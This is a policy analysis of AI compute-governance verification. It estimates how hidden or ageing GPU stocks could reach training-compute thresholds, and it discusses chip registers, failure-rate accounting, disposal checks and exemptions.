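| None | 3.1 years | 3.4 years | 3.8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3.1 years | 17 months | 172 days |
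| Threefold | 3.1 years | 128 days | 5 days |
| Sixfold | 3.1 years | 32 days | 4 hours |

The four-hour figure in the last cell is too uncertain to treat as a forecast, because it comes from raising an uncertain number to the fifth power. If the true rate were fourfold instead of sixfold, the five-year gain would be about an eighth as large. The second row is more useful. Even if methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, far below the central estimate, the stock would train the same model about six times as fast after five years, despite having lost 18% of its chips. Methods would have to improve by only about 9% a year to cancel a failure rate of 9%.

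Steady progress also gives a state a reason to wait. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a certain date and must choose its methods when the run begins. Starting later gives it better methods but less time to train. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the best length for the run is 1 ÷ ln(g) years. That is a little under seven months if methods improve sixfold a year, and 11 months if they improve threefold.

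A state with 2.9 years could therefore start at once and reach 10^27 FLOP, or keep its chips in storage and train only for the last seven months. The late run would perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, well below a legal limit of 10^27 FLOP. At sixfold annual progress, it would be equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP of today's training, 13 times as much as the longer run. Developers can update some of their methods during a run, so real runs might last longer than the formula's estimate, but a state with old chips has little reason to attempt the three-year run that a high threshold guards against.

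### Models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP each. This is the best public evidence of how much a leading developer can do with limited compute. Kaplan attributes the efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress.

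The hidden A100s, which are a 2020 design, could perform 10^26 FLOP in 106 days. On raw compute alone, that could match the final training of most of this year's Claude models. An A100 has to use 16-bit arithmetic where a newer chip might use 8-bit, but this doesn't affect the comparison because an operation counts once in either format.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A makes algorithmic progress public on the assumption that inspectors will be watching every cluster large enough to use it, and backslashN worries that unmonitored chips may already be enough to do harm.

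Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions and that the strongest Claude models may have used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods discovered since would cut this to about 10^26. Nobody outside Anthropic can check those guesses. If they are right, the A100s could train such a model in about ten and a half months with the older methods and three and a half with the newer ones, so the exception would give a verifier little reason to discount them.

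Anthropic's policy has moved the same way. When it supported SB 53, a Californian AI law, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss some quite capable models.

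With a lower threshold, the stock can lose more chips and still reach it. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in a year at 35% utilisation takes about 290,000 A100s, but reaching 10^25 takes only 2,900. If 9% of the chips failed each year, the stock would take 39 years to shrink from 100,000 to 2,900.

A state could also cross a lower threshold using smaller sites. All 100,000 A100s would draw up to about 80 megawatts, so the state would probably split them across several sites. About 12,500 fit within 10 megawatts before cooling, the level below which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can't reliably detect a site. A site that size would need more than two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 85 days to reach 10^25. Satellite detection would therefore stop working at a threshold somewhere between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten call such a threshold an "enforcement breaking point".

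### Would better methods reach the hidden chips?

The sixfold estimate comes from conditions in which companies compete freely and run as many experiments as they can afford. An agreement would change those conditions, and a secret project may not get every improvement others make.

Without an agreement, progress may well be faster than sixfold. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text from the company's own code after pretraining, the first stage of training. Since early 2026, the error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so methods are not necessarily improving seven times as fast. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, improvement on measures of the models' ability has not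 sped up to the same degree.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported in November. METR, which evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other researchers can't test the estimate properly until more of that evidence is public.

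#### Progress under an agreement

An agreement that took compute away from researchers would slow them down. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If an agreement cut research compute by 90% but left labour (including work done by AI) unchanged, progress would fall to 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of its former pace, so a sixfold yearly improvement would become 1.9-fold. If labour also fell by 90%, which is plausible because AI systems doing research also need chips, the yearly improvement would be 1.2-fold.

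Even at that rate, algorithmic progress would more than make up for chip failures. Over five years, it would cut the compute needed for a given model by a factor of about 2.5, while an annual failure rate of 4% would remove 18% of the chips, leaving the stock twice as useful as at the start. An agreement would have to slow progress by about 95% for a 9% annual failure rate to cancel the gain. The formula describes companies near their present size and may not hold for such deep cuts, so these figures give only a rough idea of how strict a ban on research would have to be.

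#### Secrecy and leaks

Plan A would make new methods public, so a hidden project could get them with almost no effort. Another reader who replied to backslashN concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that the pause could not last as long.

Today's companies are much more secretive. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as a way to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. If its methods stayed inside the company, the state in the example could not match this year's Claude models with 10^26 FLOP, and might need several times as much. If progress cuts the compute needed sixfold each year, a project two years behind the leaders would need 36 times their compute to train the same model.

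A constant delay makes the hidden project weaker at any given date but does not stop it from improving. If the leaders' methods always arrive two years late, the state still gains sixfold each year. That gain would end only if the methods stopped arriving entirely, and even then the state would keep what it had already learned and could do its own research.

Ho and colleagues left out models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, because this shortcut, called distillation, hides part of the compute behind a model's ability. If the state could distil declared models for a hidden project, it might need less compute than their estimate implies.

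A state that obtained a strong model before the agreement, pretrained by someone else, could also skip pretraining and use its old chips for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever works. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

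#### Methods that work only at scale

Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. The mixture-of-experts design might make a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient, but a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for this, so they assumed progress is equally fast at every scale. *GATE* makes the same simplification.

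If many improvements help only in large training runs, a verifier could worry less about very small stocks, because a dozen servers would gain little from them. The 100,000 A100s would get most of the benefit, because they can reach 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, about the scale at which Anthropic trained most of this year's models.

Such methods could be harder to find under a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. Some may look useless in small tests and show a benefit only in large ones, which declared laboratories could no longer run. Algorithmic progress might then slow by more than the cut in research compute alone would imply. The hidden project could run the large tests itself, but one test of 10^25 FLOP would occupy its whole stock for 11 days.

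#### Compute spent on research

The training times so far assume that the stock is used only for the final run, but companies also use a lot of compute on experiments, failed attempts and small trial models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish how they divide their compute. Their example disclosure puts 64% into research on new capabilities and 19% into serving customers. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

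A hidden project has no customers to serve, so it could use almost all its compute for research and training. If it used three-quarters for experiments, a final training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 14 months, instead of 106 days with all the compute. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take almost 12 years even without failures, so it would be impractical.

How much the state has to experiment depends on how much it can copy. If it has a detailed recipe for a model of known quality, it mainly has to adapt that recipe to its A100s, but going beyond what anyone has published takes experiments too. The Claude figures cover the training of the released models and not the research behind them, so they are a much better guide to what a state could do with Anthropic's recipe than to what it could do if it had to invent its own.

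This distinction also separates two kinds of secret project. A state that wants one dangerous model can use nearly all its compute to train it, but a state that hopes to set off an intelligence explosion also has to run large numbers of AI researchers and their experiments for years. *AI 2040* is mostly about the second kind, which is one reason its covert project progresses so slowly even with about 16 times the computing power of the A100s in this example.

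### Choosing the yardstick

Most of the disagreement over old chips is about whether to judge a hidden stock relative to everyone else's chips, as Shavit and *AI 2040* do, or by its absolute size, as Scher and colleagues do. Both sides could accept every number for the 100,000 A100s and still disagree. The only dispute about the chips themselves is over whether most GPUs break after about five years.

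A fixed compute threshold is the right measure when a verifier is judging whether a party could break the written terms of an agreement. If the terms ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the verifier needs to know that the stock can complete one in 106 days and that failures will slowly lengthen that time. The world's total compute doesn't affect the answer, and algorithmic progress doesn't either unless the parties change the limit.

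The share of the world's compute is the right measure when the danger is that a secret project will overtake the declared ones. A state seeking a lead in weapons research, for example, is unlikely to gain one with 31,500 H100-equivalents against rivals that have billions. Better methods cancel out if both sides have them, so any steady growth in the declared projects' compute leaves the hidden stock further behind. The same reasoning can apply to defence, since a weaker hidden model's absolute ability matters less if declared AI systems find and repair software flaws faster than it can exploit them.

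That measure fails if the declared stock stops growing, or if having more compute does not protect one side from the other. A model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen would pose the same risk even if a much better model existed elsewhere, unless the better model had already led to defences, such as vaccines or detectors, that people had put in place.

For harms of that kind, a fixed level of ability is the right measure but also the hardest to use. A verifier would have to know how much compute the dangerous ability takes today, how fast that amount is falling, and how many of the new methods the hidden project has. Estimates of the rate of decline alone range from no change to fiftyfold a year.

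A compute threshold is a practical substitute for this yardstick because inspectors can count chips but can't measure the ability of a model that nobody has trained yet. A fixed threshold becomes a worse substitute over time. Anthropic lowered its recommended threshold tenfold this year. At sixfold annual progress, a threshold would have to fall by that much about every 15 months to keep guarding against the same ability.

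## Accounting for failed, retired and exempted chips

A compute threshold works only if the verifier knows how many chips each party has, and that number keeps changing as chips fail, change hands or are scrapped. A party that wanted to hide working chips could report them as dead. Whether that would succeed depends on what proof of loss the verifier requires.

### What a chip register contains

Most proposals for tracking chips include a register of who owns each chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, so that auditors can find out who was responsible when a chip goes missing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would also record each chip's location and declared purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would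 track the most advanced chips from fabrication to destruction.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a register to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors check a plant's books against what they find there. For a data centre, the check would be:

chips on site = chips at the last count + chips received − chips sent elsewhere − chips destroyed

If a company began the year with 1,000,000 chips, received 50,000, sold 30,000 and destroyed 40,000, inspectors should find 980,000. An honest owner's books should balance exactly because chips are separate objects that can be counted. Nuclear plants' books always contain small measurement errors because the plants handle powders and liquids.

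Shavit proposes a directory that links each chip's unique ID to its owner. Someone would have to update it whenever a chip was resold or damaged, and inspectors would test its accuracy during the same random visits in which they check what chips have been used for. Scher and colleagues would have each party submit a new register of its covered clusters at least every 90 days, with serial numbers "where available". A party would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

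Inspectors need to see more chips if the agreement's compute limit is lower. Suppose they pick entries at random from a register of a million H100s and ask to see those chips. If 80,000 were missing, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, a sample of 36 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 80 were missing, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, they would need a sample of about 37,000 for the same chance.

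### A million declared chips

The failure records are compatible with annual failure rates of both 0.5% and 9%. If a party declares a million H100s, the verifier should expect about 5,000 failed chips in the first year at the lower rate and about 90,000 at the higher one.

A verifier that accepted any claim up to 90,000 could therefore lose track of 85,000 working chips in one year. Those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours and 10^27 FLOP in just under a year. After five years, the difference between the two rates would be about 340,000 chips.

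Chance can't explain the gap between 5,000 expected failures and 90,000 claimed ones, because at a true rate of 0.5% the yearly total would usually fall within about 140 of 5,000. A manufacturing defect could explain it, though. More than a fifth of Titan's older GPUs failed, most of them because of one faulty component. The claim is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the party cheated.

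Inspectors can require the party to hand over a processor for every loss it reports, and watch the processor being destroyed. The verifier then doesn't need to know the failure rate or whether each chip was broken, because handing in a working H100 also reduces the party's stock by one.

Inspectors would have to make sure the remains were genuine. A party could present the same pile twice, buy dead chips abroad or put an H100's label on an older card. Inspectors can't read the ID stored in a completely dead chip's circuits, so they might have to rely on a printed serial number alone. They should count processors rather than circuit boards, because an empty board doesn't show where its processor went. If 80 of the 90,000 were fake, inspectors would need to examine about 3,300 closely to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

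Fires and floods may leave chips too damaged to count. Shavit proposes an investigation if an owner loses a large number of chips or reports them destroyed beyond recognition, but expects such cases to be rare and does not define "large". That threshold should depend on the agreement's limit, and the verifier would have to add up losses across sites and years. Otherwise a state could report 50 lost chips at each of 200 sites and hide 10,000 without triggering an investigation.

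Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with unclear evidence of a violation could ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site or organisation more closely, then request more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could demand that the party switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that a party can't build up a serious violation from many small ones. Chip losses can be ambiguous in this way, because any one of them could be innocent.

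### Chips that died before the register existed

Verifiers can check losses by counting the remains of chips only if the losses happen after the register begins. Suppose sales records show that a country bought a million A100s about seven years before an agreement, but it declares only 700,000 and says the other 300,000 failed and went to recyclers.

| Annual failure rate | Expected failures after seven years |
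|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 34,000 |
| 4% | about 244,000 |
| 9% | about 467,000 |

The claimed number of failures is slightly high for a failure rate of 4%, the best single estimate, but quite possible. If the true rate was 0.5%, about 266,000 working A100s are missing. Together they are as fast as about 84,000 H100s, which is enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year.

The failure rate matters most for legacy chips, because the verifier has no failed units to count. It would have to look for other evidence, such as warranty claims, recyclers' invoices, orders for replacements and interviews with technicians. Owners could make this much easier by keeping their failed chips from now on.

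### Disposal and storage

Scher and colleagues would count broken, defective and surplus chips as working ones until the agreement's technical body had certified their destruction. Owners would need oversight to destroy chips and permission to salvage or resell their parts. Governments might also buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody could repair them for use at an unmonitored site. Even at $1,000 each, buying 40,000 broken chips a year would cost $40 million, compared with about $25 billion for a million new H100s.

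The salvage rule would inconvenience honest owners, who use parts from dead boards to repair others, but a hidden programme that can't order spares needs those parts even more. The restriction seems reasonable as long as the verifier approves ordinary repairs quickly. Scher and colleagues also propose that authorities monitor the chip repair trade as part of anti-smuggling work.

A party could also exaggerate failures to get more new chips. The draft agreement allows a cap on yearly production that leaves room to replace ageing chips. If a party with a million chips could claim replacements for 90,000 failures when only 5,000 had occurred, it would gain 85,000 extra new chips and might also keep the working chips it had reported as failed. The verifier could prevent this by allowing only one replacement for each chip it had certified as destroyed.

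A chip that is switched off is easier to check than one that is running. Chips need server racks, cooling and network equipment to do any training, so inspectors can see that they are idle if, as Scher and Thiergart put it, they are stacked on a table. But the owner could put them back in servers after the inspectors leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear material between visits. A verifier could seal crates of GPUs in the same way and check the seals instead of recounting every chip. Chips may keep well in storage, so the verifier should not discount them for the years they spend in a crate.

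### Where retired chips go

Companies often keep retired accelerators and move them from training to less demanding work. This is the easiest kind of retirement for verifiers to track, because only the chips' location and use change in the register.

Resale is harder to track. Many of the buyers should still be easy to find, because most organisations equipped to run used GPUs already have data centres, and a verifier would probably be monitoring the larger ones. Kshirsagar's analysis for Princeton CITP predicts that these buyers won't be able to absorb all the used chips. If so, dealers could end up with the surplus, which they could store in an ordinary warehouse.

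Small sales are the hardest to trace. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, reported an underground market in Shenzhen for small quantities of smuggled AI chips, and a video of someone who seemed to have four illegally obtained H100s. One sale of four chips hardly matters, but 20,000 such sales would total 80,000 H100s. The trade has since grown far beyond what CNAS knew of in 2023, when its best guess was that smugglers had moved relatively few chips.

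A chip that fails under warranty may go back to the manufacturer, which may repair it and send it to a different customer. The register should list the manufacturer as the holder while it has the chip. If the first owner could instead report the chip as dead, the repaired chip might return to use without an entry in the register.

Parts dealers and recyclers probably keep the records least useful to a verifier. A dealer may split a server among several buyers, and a recycler that buys circuit boards by weight has no commercial reason to record serial numbers. The proposals for chip registers do not estimate how many accelerators take each route or how complete the existing records are. A verifier could license recyclers and pay them for each processor they recorded and handed over.

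All these problems are worse for older generations, because many of those chips will have been scrapped before anyone thought to record them. A100s missing from the records are therefore weaker evidence of cheating than the same number of missing new chips, but just as many of them could still work.

### Three rules for old chips

| Rule | Cost | Main error | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt chips after a set age | Lowest, because inspectors ignore old chips | Working chips drop out of the count | All the exempt chips that a party could gather would be too few to reach the limit |
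| Weight chips by speed and expected survival | Moderate, because the verifier needs sales records and failure data | Too high a failure rate hides working chips | The verifier assumes few failures and uses survival weights only for chips it can't see |
| Count chips fully until inspectors verify their destruction | Highest, because inspectors track every chip to the end | Dead chips without remains stay on the books | The first register is nearly complete and the parties can settle old losses |

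An age exemption is simple, but a chip does not become less capable when it qualifies. A state could store its chips until they qualify, or buy exempt ones from other owners. The exemption would be safest under an agreement whose limit rises with the frontier, because old chips would eventually be too slow to matter. Under a fixed limit, it would be safe only if nearly all the old chips had failed or very few had ever existed.

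Weighting is more accurate if the verifier knows the failure rate. An A100 has about 0.32 times the 16-bit speed of an H100. If 4% of A100s fail each year, 73% will still work after eight years, so a missing A100 of that age should count as 0.32 × 0.73, or about 0.23 of an H100. The weight would be 0.30 at an annual failure rate of 0.5% and 0.15 at 9%.

The weight should be discounted for possible failure only when a chip is missing. If inspectors have just seen an A100 running, they know it has survived, so it should count at its full speed of 0.32.

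A register would improve these weights over time. Records of certified destruction would show how declared chips fail after year six, which is the evidence verifiers most lack today. A party could distort the records by handing in working chips as dead ones, but it would have to give up 10,000 working chips a year to raise the apparent failure rate of a million chips by one percentage point.

The full counting rule that Scher and colleagues propose doesn't depend on a failure rate. Counting would be fairly cheap. At one minute per chip, one inspector could count 40,000 dead processors in about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. Secure transport, supervised destruction and visits to many small owners would probably cost more.

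The rule's weakness is that countries can never prove some genuine losses. The country with 300,000 missing A100s might be telling the truth, but full counting would treat all of them as working chips indefinitely. For these older gaps, the verifier could instead count only the share of missing chips expected to still work, assuming a low failure rate, and use full counting for every chip that has entered the register. Neither method would reveal chips missing from both the sales records and the declaration.

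### How exemptions add up

Suppose an agreement exempted chips after eight years. By mid-2034, the exemption would cover everything sold up to mid-2026, or roughly 44 million H100-equivalents. If 4% failed each year, about 32 million would still work. A state that gathered one in 400 of them would have 80,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year. If the agreement set a limit of 10^24 FLOP, one in 400,000 would be enough to reach it in the same time.

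Exemptions for small owners raise the same problem. Shavit would exempt individual buyers who hold a small fraction of all chips, and Baker and colleagues also consider an exemption for small quantities. One good reason for such exemptions is privacy, a concern that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* raises. But even 0.1% of today's total is about 44,000 H100-equivalents, so a verifier should limit the absolute amount it exempts, not just the fraction.

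The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and 5,000 such groups could contain up to 80,000. The draft forbids owners to combine groups, and buying chips from thousands of people would be hard to keep secret. A state that already controlled many groups, for example through its universities and agencies, could combine them more secretly.

Exempt chips could also add compute to a training run that inspectors already know about. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that new methods for training on mixed hardware could let a party use older, unregistered chips alongside tracked ones and secretly cross a threshold. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and inspectors see a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP on registered chips, about 2,500 exempt A100s at 40% utilisation could supply the remaining 10^25 FLOP in a year.

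Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against such combinations with a safety margin, such as halving the threshold for each type of violation. In this example, runs on registered chips would have to stay below 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier would have to be confident that the party's exempt chips could not supply the other half. About 12,500 A100s could supply it in a year.
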